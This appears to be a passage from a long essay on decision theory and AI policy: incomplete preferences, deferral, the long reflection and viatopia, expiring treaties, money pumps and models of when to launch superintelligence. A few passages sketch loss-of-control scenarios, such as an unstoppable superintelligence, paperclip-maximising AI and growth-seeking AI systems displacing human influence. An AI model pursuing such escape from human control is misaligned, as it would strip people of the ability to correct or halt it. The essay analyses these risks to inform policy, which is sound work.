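In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked participants in an experiment to choose between a certain sum of money and a lottery with two equally likely prizes, and let them defer the choice to a second session. Anyone who committed at once received a small bonus, so a person who considered the two options equally good should have committed. Enough people gave up the bonus for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are significantly incomplete. The result is good evidence that people will give up a bonus to defer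 a choice, but weaker evidence that their preferences are incomplete, because some may have expected to learn something useful before the second session.

A government might adopt deferral as a policy. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, examine a rule they call Cautious Deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." They assume that an agent's rankings of menus, meaning sets of options to choose from later, satisfy the usual axioms of independence and continuity. They prove that an agent who follows the rule and is even slightly indecisive can never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it.

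This result is surprisingly strong, because people often have good reasons to remove options, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A government might want a treaty that prevents its successors from joining a race to superintelligence. If it consistently followed Cautious Deferral, it could not want such a treaty, even if it was undecided only about something minor. The rule therefore seems too crude to guide policy on irreversible choices, where binding oneself can be valuable.

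Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, trace the result to an assumption that indecision will disappear if the agent keeps its options open. They borrow Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness, which roughly matches the one between removable and permanent gaps in a ranking. An agent with tentative incompleteness has reason to keep both options, since it may later discover which is better. If the incompleteness is assertive, keeping both has no such benefit and may be distressing. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prisoner at Auschwitz must choose which of her two children will live, and she would surely have preferred not to have the choice. Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper, in *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment*, similarly find that people who dislike indecision, and expect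 it to last until they have to choose, prefer menus with fewer undominated options.

The value of waiting therefore depends on why a government cannot rank its options. Suppose it must put advanced AI under either national or international control. On one valuation, national control scores 80 and international control scores 40. On the other, the scores are reversed. A year of public deliberation would lower the score of whichever option the government then chose by 10 points.

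If one valuation is correct but the government doesn't know which, deliberation might reveal it. Suppose each is equally likely to be correct. Choosing either option now has an expected score of 60, while deliberating and then choosing the right one scores 70, so deferring is better.

Suppose instead that neither valuation is more correct than the other, and that after a year the government will settle on one of them, with each equally likely.

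| Choice | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| National control now | 80 | 40 |
| International control now | 40 | 80 |
| Toss a coin now | 60 | 60 |
| Deliberate, then choose | 50 | 50 |

Deliberation now scores 50 on both valuations, because it is equally likely to lead to the option that scores 70 after the delay and the one that scores 30. Tossing a coin today scores higher on both. Deliberation might still make the decision more legitimate, which these scores leave out, but it could not reveal a better option. If Chang is right that a government can create a reason by committing to one option, it can do so today and avoid the loss from delay.

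Deliberation can resolve only some kinds of incomparability, and a government will rarely be sure which kind it faces. It could reasonably defer the choice for a while in case deliberation produces an answer. Setting a deadline in advance would limit what it loses by waiting if no answer exists.

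## Keeping a society's options open

A government that defers a choice for a year can expect to make it itself, but after a century the choice will fall to other people, who may have different values and less freedom to act. Even so, some philosophers recommend leaving the largest decisions about the long-run future to later generations, who may know better.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has five premises.

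1. Nobody now knows which long-run future would be best.
2. Later generations could know more about this.
3. They would be able to act on what they knew.
4. They would want to act on it.
5. Leaving the choice to them costs less than it gains.

If all five are true, present societies should avoid closing off futures that their successors might want.

The case for the first two premises comes from the history of moral mistakes. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces an interview in which MacAskill observes that Aristotle was brilliant and morally committed, yet defended slavery because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making errors just as deep. In Stein's summary, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, the next step is that future generations will probably have greater insight than we do, so we should not impose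 our judgements on them. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a generation whose values had changed for the worse would also regard the change as progress. But later generations will at least know more facts, including which of today's predictions about AI came true.

The third and fourth premises matter as much as the second, because the option is worth nothing if any of them fails. Suppose a well-informed choice would be worth 50 points more than a guess made today. Suppose also that successors have a 0.8 chance of learning enough, a 0.6 chance of still having the power to act if they do, and a 0.5 chance of caring enough to use that power if they have it. If successors who fail do no worse than today's guess, leaving the choice open is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 50 = 12 points. Someone who considered only what successors might learn would value it at 40 points and would accept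 delays that lose far more than 12. Raising the chance that successors are free to act from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the value from 12 points to 18.

### The long reflection

The best-known version of the idea is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the passage of Ord's book *The Precipice* that introduces it. Humanity would first achieve existential security, a state in which the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then take its time deciding which possible future would best realise its potential.

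In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million years. They would put off settling other star systems and commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as empathy and cooperation. AI systems could supply arguments, but he thought it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. If civilisation lasts a billion years, reflecting for 10,000 years is like taking seven hours of an 80-year life to choose a career. By 2026, he had come to think that help from superintelligent AI might make the process much shorter.

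The long reflection postpones the settlement of space, but not AI development or the cure of disease, so even from the person-affecting standpoint the reflection itself may sacrifice little. Reaching existential security first is the larger sacrifice. Supporters of the fast path and the paced path could both hope for a long reflection but disagree about which path is more likely to lead to one.

### Viatopia and its definition

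MacAskill now prefers the broader term "viatopia", which he defines in the Forethought essay on post-superintelligence society as an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form it could take. He contrasts this aim with utopianism, which aims directly for an ideal society, and with protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for solving urgent problems one at a time. For someone lost in the wilderness, utopianism is like guessing at a path, protopianism is like dealing with dwindling supplies, and aiming for viatopia is like climbing to higher ground for a better view.

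In an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether the idea was vacuous. MacAskill conceded that it is mainly a framework but argued it affects what people should do. A utopian might build an AI that pursues one favourite moral theory, and a protopian might rush to end disease. Someone aiming for viatopia would reject the utopian's plan and would accept slower cures to avoid locking in a very bad future.

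The formal definition is that a society s is a viatopia if

E(s) ≥ ½ × B,

where E(s) is the society's expected value and B is the value of a best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. An outcome means a whole history, so a valuation can count it against a future that a dictator brought it about. If B is 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90, and otherwise of one worth nothing, has an expected value of 54 and qualifies.

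The definition extends to several valuations if E(s) and B are calculated separately for each. It then needs no common scale, unlike minimax regret and expected value, but it does need a meaningful zero. A society that scores 40 when the best feasible outcome scores 100 does not qualify, but it would if 100 were added to every score, making these 140 and 200. The natural zero is a future that contains nothing good or bad. This creates a problem for valuations that count only suffering. If the best feasible outcome scores −10, half of that is −5, so a society would have to do better than the best feasible outcome to qualify.

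Suppose a future's value is proportional to the resources people devote to art and self-government under one valuation, and to blissful experience under another.

| How successors use their resources | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| All for art and self-government | 100 | 10 |
| All for bliss | 10 | 100 |
| Half for each | 55 | 55 |

A society that is sure to divide its resources equally is a viatopia on both valuations. If a third valuation conflicts just as sharply with the other two, an equal division would score only 40 on each. No other division would reach 50 on all three, because that takes a total of at least 150 and the scores always add up to 120. So if the government accepts three such valuations and the gap between them is permanent, no possible society is a viatopia on every one. If the gap is removable, successors who discovered which valuation was correct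 could devote everything to it and score 100. The definition therefore still applies under a partial ordering, but sometimes no society meets it. It would be easier to meet with valuations on which a modest share of resources provides most of the value.

MacAskill offers an alternative definition for people who reject numerical values, on which a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. Elsewhere, he defines "near-best" as having at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, which people who reject numerical values cannot use. Calling an outcome near-best whenever no feasible outcome is clearly better would include a future entirely devoted to bliss, which scores only 10 on the first valuation. If an outcome must be near-best on every valuation, no future in the table counts. The condition about astronomically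 bad outcomes is easier to apply, since people who disagree about the best future often agree that permanent slavery would be among the worst.

### Which goods are useful on every valuation?

John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things, such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill proposes societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. If such goods exist, a government could pursue them without ranking the futures. The five goods he suggests are plausible, but each can make things worse in some circumstances.

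| Proposed good | When more of it could be worse |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | Those in power spend it on ends that the valuation condemns |
| Knowledge and technology | Dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone can control them |
| Ability to coordinate | The strong coordinate to exclude everyone else |
| Gains from trade | The trade harms people who take no part in it |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Achieving it requires permanent surveillance |

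Rawls's primary goods help the person who has them, but a society contains people with conflicting aims, and its wealth and technology help whoever controls them. Someone who thinks a regime's aims are terrible should want it to be poor and badly organised. Abundance, technology and coordination are therefore useful on every valuation only in a society that already gives each valuation some weight.

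Low catastrophic risk is the strongest candidate, provided that "catastrophe" covers only outcomes that are bad under every accepted valuation. The objection in the table applies to one way of achieving it, and a safer way would be better on every view. Factual knowledge about where each path leads is the next strongest candidate, with exceptions such as instructions for making a pathogen.

MacAskill also wants a viatopia to encourage people to reflect on their values and to let better arguments win. Many people would welcome this, but a religious community that believes it already knows the truth might see widespread questioning as a loss.

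### Options that fail in bad futures

*The Precipice* and similar works give option value as a reason to prevent extinction, because if civilisation survives, people can learn whether its future is worth having and can still end it later. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* replies that the inhabitants of a terrible future would probably lack both the power and the will to stop it, since a world whose inhabitants had both would be unlikely to be so terrible. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious agents. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who argues that leaving the decision to successors protects against suffering only when thoughtful altruists are in charge, which is when people who worry about suffering least need that protection.

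Gloor still thinks some option value remains. Even thoughtful altruists might have suffering left to prevent, and they could discover considerations that change which risks seem worst. One reader fairly complained that the title claims too much, since the essay criticises option value only as a reason to prevent extinction. Preventing a dictatorship also keeps options open, by leaving successors freer to act. But in a future where they have already lost that freedom, nothing they learn will help. The essay concludes that some effort should go directly into preventing the worst outcomes, which seems right.

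MacAskill is not sure that our successors would find the right moral answers, even in a good future. He told 80,000 Hours that people might not want to reflect, or might start from bad intuitions and reason well to the wrong answer. Wiblin added that they might reach the right answer and ignore it. MacAskill thinks large parts of humanity could converge on one moral view, but that all eight billion people could also end up with different ones.

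### Dangerous options and who controls them

A society that can choose any future can also choose a terrible one, or lose control by accident. Ord proposes making the options that would close off many others harder to take, for example by requiring a delay or a large supermajority. This fits the graded measure of irreversibility, since removing one option can leave more futures reachable overall. MacAskill gives the example of the convention that wrote the United States constitution, where about 40 people spent three months agreeing mostly on procedures. They locked in a method for changing course, whereas a constitution that gave one family absolute power would have locked in much more. But somebody has to enforce the rules, and an authority that can stop everyone else from taking dangerous options could misuse that power.

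It also matters whose options stay open. In a comment on the option value essay, one reader imagines AI systems that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first hold a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue. That reflection would not reassure anyone else. Another commenter worries that even after much reflection, humans might still endorse harsh retribution or accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits.

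Waiting also favours whoever holds power in the meantime. MacAskill wants power to be widely distributed, because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views and would hear too little criticism to correct them. He acknowledges that if many groups could each cause a catastrophe, having only a few groups, or one, might be safer. Concentrating power might keep more futures open by preventing extinction, while distributing it might do so by preventing tyranny. People who disagree about how bad these two outcomes are will disagree about which arrangement keeps more futures open.

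MacAskill favors compromise. In an early interview, he suggested dividing the universe among ten billion people, at perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. People wouldn't have to agree about values, so this could work even if the gap between their valuations is permanent. But some choices can't be divided, such as whether to build superintelligence, because building it in one half of the world would also affect the other half.

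### Deferral that never ends

Each generation could repeat the argument for deferring and leave the decision to the next. One reader of the viatopia essay welcomed this and hoped that society would never give a final answer. But waiting usually carries some risk. Suppose society reflects for 10,000 years and each century brings a 0.1% chance of permanent disaster. The total risk is then about 9.5%, so if a disaster leaves nothing of value, reflecting is worthwhile only if it makes the surviving future more than about 10.5% better. Even a very safe society should stop reflecting when another century is likely to improve the choice by less than the risk it adds. If the best futures are incomparable, that point may come early, because no amount of thought would produce a ranking.

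Society may also change while people are deliberating. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if evolutionary processes irrevocably erode everything of value. This could happen without anyone choosing it, if firms, states or AI systems that pursued only growth gradually displaced the rest. By the time philosophers reached a conclusion, the people who shared it might have no influence. Preventing this would require limits on competition, so a society cannot keep its options open just by leaving things alone.

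### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless a later government renews them. The term could be 20 years, or it could end once computers had done a certain amount of work, so that the term would be shorter if AI made everything happen faster. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years.

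A successful example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because the initial terms were temporary. MacAskill thinks this approach suits questions nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as which rights AI systems should have and who may own resources in space.

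Temporary agreements have two drawbacks: people cannot plan around rules that may disappear, and whoever has gained power since the first agreement will have more influence over the second. Expiry also affects bans and permissions differently. Once a ban on superintelligence lapses, developers may build one, and renewing the ban will not undo that. Ending a permission is also too late if someone has already used it to build one. An expiry date on a ban therefore keeps the fast path available, but an expiry date on a permission may not preserve any alternative. Temporary terms work best for institutions, because a later government can replace them.

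MacAskill would also delay claims to resources beyond Earth. For example, countries could agree now on limits that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They would give up little today, and they would preserve the possibility of a future in which no single country or company turns a brief technological lead into permanent control. There may be little time to reach such an agreement, since a country that expects to win the race has less reason to sign.

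### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply the idea to governments. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly prepare to regulate well later.

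Winter and Bullock propose requiring companies to report on their models, protecting whistleblowers, hiring experts and securing model weights against theft. They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions, which can quickly become outdated. A California bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for a leading system. Winter and Bullock also oppose barring American states from regulating AI before Congress has a replacement for state laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so such a ban would be hard to reverse.

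Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers rather than companies. For example, one reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would spend almost without limit, even on a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That reasoning works only if the measure is unlikely to do harm. A 5% chance of gaining 100 would not justify a 10% chance that a government abuses its new powers and causes a loss of 60. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list because of this danger.

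Winter and Bullock's strategy keeps both light and strict regulation available, but development continues in the meantime. This amounts to the fast path with a better-prepared government. It is probably better than the fast path alone under most valuations, though that does not show it is better than pacing or halting. They consider a treaty against frontier AI development a bad policy, but futures without superintelligence stay reachable only if governments act before somebody builds it. The speed of progress in 2026 makes their first assumption easier to accept, but it also leaves less time to build institutions that take years to set up.

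### A list of low-regret policies

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published 23 recommendations in response to the July open letter on pacing. IFP looked for low-regret policies, which have few downsides or bring other benefits even if the danger turns out to be small. Each policy should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should barely slow the spread of existing AI. It also should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

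Some of the recommendations are cheap by the AI industry's standards. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. An early-warning system for new pathogens would cost $80 million a year and also detect natural outbreaks. RAND estimates that a small data centre secure enough to protect model weights from hostile states would cost $37 million to $50 million.

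Proposals on verification, meaning ways for rivals to check how each other's AI chips are being used, may be the most valuable for keeping options open. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Without these methods, governments that wanted to limit the most dangerous research might have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut down whole data centres. IFP warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. Better verification would preserve the option of restricting some research while continuing the rest.

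IFP's tests mostly guard against doing too much. A policy that has few downsides if alignment is tractable may cause great regret if alignment is hard and governments did nothing else. IFP answers that these policies are preparations, and that companies should move resources away from the most dangerous work once an agreed risk threshold is crossed. That is reasonable if the warning comes early enough.

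Other recommendations are low-regret only for people with certain values. IFP estimates that tighter export controls and better security could, in the best case, extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. The United States could use the extra time to slow down safely, but someone who fears concentrated power would see a longer lead as a danger in itself. IFP also wants Congress to make it easier to build power plants and data centres, which supporters of a halt would regret even if it cost nothing. The pathogen system and the research on verification are much easier to defend as worthwhile on nearly every view.

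## How a series of permissible choices can end badly

A government that keeps its options open will have to choose again later, perhaps many times, and sometimes between paths it cannot rank. Each choice may be permissible on its own, but together they can leave the government worse off than when it started, on every valuation it accepts. Philosophers study this problem using money pumps.

### The pump step by step

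Ruth Chang suggested the simplest version for unranked options in 1997. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses it and illustrates such options with a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). A-minus is the same egg with a dollar less in the owner's pocket. The owner prefers A to A-minus but cannot rank either against B.

1. The owner has A, and a trader offers B for it. Neither is better, so the swap is permissible.
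2. The trader then offers A-minus for B. Again neither is better, so this swap is permissible too.
3. The owner now has A-minus, and could have kept A for nothing.

If A and B were equally good, the owner would refuse the second trade, because losing a dollar would make the egg worse than the album.

The losses can also add up. Bales and colleagues describe an agent who swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to a slightly better version, and then swaps that for A. Each time the agent repeats this cycle, it ends up with A again and ten cents less.

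A government can make itself worse off through a series of permissible choices even without a trader. In the example of the three paths, when there is a 0.3 chance that alignment is hard, the fast path scores 70 on the first valuation and 40 on the second, and the paced path scores 61 and 50. Suppose every change of path lowers both scores by 5 points, because companies abandon half-finished work and patients wait longer for cures.

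| Changes so far | Current path | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 70 | 40 |
| 1 | Paced | 56 | 45 |
| 2 | Fast | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | Paced | 46 | 35 |
| 4 | Fast | 50 | 20 |

Each change is better on one valuation and worse on the other. If the government compares only staying with changing, both maximality and E-admissibility permit every change. After four changes, the government is back on the fast path and has lost 20 points on each valuation.

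The example assumes that the government gained nothing from its time on the paced path. If developers had used those years to make alignment easier, the late fast path might be better than the early one, and returning to it would be sensible. A policy reversal is therefore not proof of a money pump.

### What irreversibility changes

Irreversibility limits the number of trades in a money pump, because repeating the trades requires returning to an earlier option. Once developers have built a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, no later decision can return society to a world without one, so the government cannot repeat the cycle.

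But irreversibility also makes each loss permanent. The owner of the egg could undo the damage if the trader would sell A back for B. In AI policy, nobody can recover two lost years or a lost lead over a rival, so the fast path started late may be the only fast path left.

Irreversibility also biases repeated choices. Suppose a government cannot rank the fast and paced paths, tosses a coin between them at the start of every term, and can never leave the fast path once it has taken it. The chance that it is still on the paced path after five terms is 1/32, or about 3%. Even if it has only a 10% chance of taking the fast path each term, the chance that it is still on the paced path after twenty terms is about 12%. Both paths were permissible at every choice, but choosing repeatedly strongly favours the path that the government cannot leave. The government may also take that path late, after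 accepting the drawbacks of pacing for years. To give the two paths an even chance, it has to toss the coin once and keep to the result.

### The argument that rankings must be complete

Gustafsson (2022) concludes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that preferences with gaps are irrational. His main premise is that nobody should knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free.

The example of the egg and the album does not establish this conclusion by itself, because the owner could refuse either trade. Gustafsson argues that the first trade was the mistake, because the owner gave up A, which is better than what they ended up with. At the second trade, they only exchanged B for something that was not worse. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person actually does next, so the first trade is a mistake even if the owner then keeps the album. More generally,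 people should not give up A for a choice that could permissibly end in something worse than A and cannot end in anything better.

An owner who takes this precaution avoids the simple pump but not a longer one. Let B-minus be slightly worse than B, and A-double-minus slightly worse than A-minus. No version of A can be ranked against any version of B. The owner starts with A and knows all the offers in advance.

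| Stage | Accept the offer | Refuse the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop with A-minus | Go to stage 2 |
| 2 | Stop with A-double-minus | Go to stage 3 |
| 3 | Stop with B | Go to stage 4 |
| 4 | Stop with B-minus | Keep A |

The owner reasons backwards from the end. At stage 4, both choices are permissible, so refusing B at stage 3 might lead to B-minus, which is worse, and cannot lead to anything better. The precaution therefore requires the owner to accept B at stage 3. This means that at stage 2 the owner is in effect choosing between A-double-minus and B, and may choose either. Refusing A-minus at stage 1 might therefore lead to A-double-minus, which is worse, and cannot lead to anything better. So the precaution requires the owner to accept A-minus immediately, although refusing every offer would have kept A.

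This pump is stronger than the simple one because the owner has no permissible way out. But it depends on the precaution, which is hard to accept because the owner pays to avoid a later choice that they fully control, when they could refuse every offer. Gustafsson answers that nothing would oblige them to keep A at stage 4, since only the options that remain should matter at any stage. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this last claim as the critical assumption, and most replies to Gustafsson reject it.

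Gustafsson also answers the objection that no finite mind could rank every possible outcome. He regards a preference as a disposition to rank two options when one compares them. On this view, a mind can have preferences without storing a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator can add pairs of numbers without storing every sum.

Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument doesn't show whether the fast or the paced path is better, because any complete ranking would protect the government from this pump. He gives it a reason to settle on an exchange rate between its values, but no reason to think that rate is correct.

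### Remembering what one turned down

In his essay, Thornley replies to writers on AI safety who claim that advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. He proposes that agents with incomplete preferences follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. The owner of the egg may swap it for the album but must then refuse A-minus, because it is worse than the A they gave up.

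Thornley proves that this policy never requires agents to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the later choices. Suppose it did require this of an agent that turned down A and now faces B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both remaining options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have avoided the choice that led to them.

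Under this policy, the losses in the table of policy changes stop after the first change. The government has given up a fast path worth 70 and 40, so it is not allowed to return to one worth 60 and 30.

Governments lack the foresight that the proof assumes. Suppose rivals unexpectedly break an agreement, and the paced path's values fall to 40 and 25. The late fast path is now better on both valuations, but Thornley's policy, read literally, still forbids it because it is worse than the fast path the government could have taken earlier.

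Sami Petersen avoids this problem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first identifies which of the remaining plans are acceptable by its present preferences. Among those, it avoids any plan that was worse than another available plan at an earlier stage. Because the agent considers the past only when choosing among acceptable plans, the government in this example would be free to leave the paced path. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, and extends the result to many cases where chance affects the outcome.

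One worry is that such agents gradually come to act as if their preferences were complete. Petersen responds with the example of a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could equally well have started towards the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves the problem to the first step. Both points apply when the agent is a government. The first government was free to choose either path, but its successors, if they follow the rule, inherit a decision that looks just like a preference.

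### The price of a memory

Rules that take past refusals into account make the right choice depend on history. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* shows how strange this is with two cases that can be adapted to AI. One country chose international control of AI over a slightly better version of the national control now on offer. Another chose national control over a slightly better version of the international control now on offer. Both countries can now choose between the same two arrangements. Such a rule requires the first to keep international control and the second to keep national control, even though their options are identical.

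According to the paper, this is the sunk-cost fallacy. Money already spent on a half-built canal is no reason to finish it, and an option that no longer exists is likewise no reason to choose one remaining option over another. The paper concludes that people who pump themselves in this way are no less rational than people who don't. Gustafsson agrees that past refusals are irrelevant but concludes instead that the gaps themselves are irrational.

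The comparison with the canal seems only partly right. Someone who finishes a worthless canal does worse by their present standards, but people can use past options to choose between unranked ones without doing worse. The paper says they may use past options as a tie-breaker but are not required to. A government can therefore adopt the rule because it prevents waste, whether or not it would be irrational to do otherwise.

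Keeping to the rule is harder for an institution than for a person. Officials need a record of which options their predecessors turned down, how good those options seemed, and which valuations those judgments relied on. A company may lose this knowledge when staff leave, and a new owner may see no reason to honour the previous owner's refusals.

A more serious difficulty is that successors may hold different values. The table of policy changes could also describe two parties that alternate in office, one accepting only the first valuation and the other only the second. Starting from the fast path, the second party changes to the paced path and gains 5 points by its own standard. The first party then changes back and gains 4 points by its own standard. After four changes, each party is 20 points worse off by its own standard. Each party's ranking is already complete, so neither complete preferences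 nor a rule that only breaks ties would have helped.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* compares a person's earlier and later selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison applies almost literally to successive governments. A party that expects its successor to reverse its policy may leave the path alone, because changing it would only waste 10 points. The parties could also agree to make changes more difficult. If each change meant losing more than 10 points, neither would want to make one. But this would also keep society on its current path, so the party that disliked that path would probably want something in return.

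### Plans that new information overturns

Reversals can also occur when an agent has one valuation and one unchanging set of imprecise probabilities. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays 90. The table gives the range of expected values for two bets, before the draw and after an announcement that the ball is not yellow.

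| Bet | Before the draw | After hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | Exactly 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 30 to 90 |

Under gamma-maximin, the agent compares only the lowest value in each range. Before the draw, it chooses black or yellow, by 60 to 30. After the announcement, it chooses red or yellow, by 30 to 0. The bet on black or yellow was safe because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones, and that offset disappears once yellow is ruled out. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so the agent can foresee that with the information it will in effect hold the bet on red or yellow, whose guaranteed value is only 30. It would therefore pay almost 30 to commit to black or yellow before the announcement or, as in the two-urn example from Bradley and Steele, to avoid the information.

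The same structure could arise in AI policy. Suppose a regulator must decide which of two safety methods developers will use. There is a one in three chance that only the first method works. Otherwise, either only the second works or both do, and nobody knows how likely each is. The regulator plans to require the second method, which has a two in three chance of working. A free and accurate test then shows that only one of the methods works, but not which one. Under gamma-maximin, the regulator now switches to the first method. The regulator had known it might learn this, but companies that spent two years preparing for the second method have wasted their effort.

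The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that such behaviour casts doubt on theories that treat aversion to unknown probabilities as rational. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld has used sequences of choices to argue for E-admissibility over gamma-maximin. Under E-admissibility or maximality, the regulator could keep to its plan, because both methods remain acceptable after the test.

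Marciano Siniscalchi replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the agent does value information, but also values commitment, and refuses the information only because accepting it means losing control over what it will do later. In the urn example, an agent that could hear the announcement and still be bound to its original bet would lose nothing by listening. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, offers some support for separating the value of information from the value of commitment by proving that agents with coherent imprecise probabilities defer, in one sense, to their better-informed selves.

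Siniscalchi's reply explains the behaviour well, but it does not show that the regulator should keep to the original plan. When the time comes, the regulator will think the first method safer, and Gustafsson would ask why it should follow a plan it would then prefer to abandon. The best answer is that other people have relied on the plan. A body that promises to decide after seeing the evidence should therefore say in advance what it will do after each possible result, and make it hard for itself to do otherwise. If it promises only to consider the evidence, nobody can plan around its decision, and it may have a reason to avoid the evidence.

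### Commitment by small steps

A society can also close off a path without taking any step that looks irreversible. Suppose a government considers twenty expansions of AI in turn, across its ministries, its armed forces and AI research. Each would lower the chance that people could still halt AI development by 4 percentage points, taking it from 90% at the start to 10% at the end. On every accepted valuation, a guaranteed ability to halt is worth 50 points, so each expansion loses 2 points, while bringing a benefit of 1 point. Officials who ignore any change of less than 5 percentage points will count the benefits but not the losses, and will approve every expansion. Society will then gain 20 points in benefits but lose 40 because it is less likely to be able to halt AI development.

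Lowering the threshold to 3 percentage points would catch these expansions, but a ministry could then split each one in two to stay below it. The officials need to measure the total change since a fixed date instead of the change each proposal adds. The graded measure of irreversibility can do this if its baseline remains the situation before the first step.

Early steps can also make later ones hard to refuse. Suppose a limited deployment of AI in public services would bring a benefit of 10, and expanding it to full control would do harm worth 40. The government approves the limited version and intends to stop there. But once the services depend on AI and the experienced staff have left, refusing to expand would do harm worth 60. The government will then expand, because the total is −30 if it expands and −50 if it refuses, so the limited deployment was worth −30 from the start. This can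 happen even when all the outcomes can be ranked. To avoid it, officials have to value each step by what their successors will probably do next, even if they themselves intend to stop.

When officials use several valuations, they should also watch for switches in which one justifies each step. If every step in a series is an improvement on the same valuation and at the same probabilities, the score rises each time, so the series cannot end below its starting point on that view. The losses in the table of policy changes were possible only because the government justified one change by the second valuation and the next by the first. Before approving another step, officials could ask whether any single accepted view favours the whole series over staying at the start. A steady fast path or a steady paced path could pass this test, but alternating between them would fail. New evidence can be a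 good reason to change direction, but officials should be suspicious of a change of valuation that comes just when the previous one has become inconvenient.

These checks are useful only while the government can still act on them. In the example of the twenty expansions, officials who added up the changes after the fifth expansion would find a 70% chance that people could still halt development. If they waited until after the eighteenth, they would find an 18% chance.

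## Models of how long to delay superintelligence

Officials who want to act while they still can need to know roughly how long to delay superintelligence. A few philosophers and economists have built models to estimate the best delay in years. The results range from launching superintelligence at once to never launching it. Disagreements about facts explain part of this range, but much of it comes from what each model counts as a loss.

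### The surgery analogy

Bostrom's 2026 paper contains the most detailed of these models. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, and objects that the comparison some writers make to Russian roulette treats doing nothing as safe. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation a small daily risk of death keeps adding up, and a successful operation would bring many more years of life. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, so the decision is about when to operate as well as whether to.

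His simplest model, which compares launching now with never launching, favours a launch as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. More generally, launching is better if that risk, x, satisfies

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If medicine adds only 20 years and quality stays the same, the threshold falls to 33%, so the very high threshold depends on people living very long lives.

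### The best date to launch

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 when it falls by 10% a year), the two effects balance when the risk has come down to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

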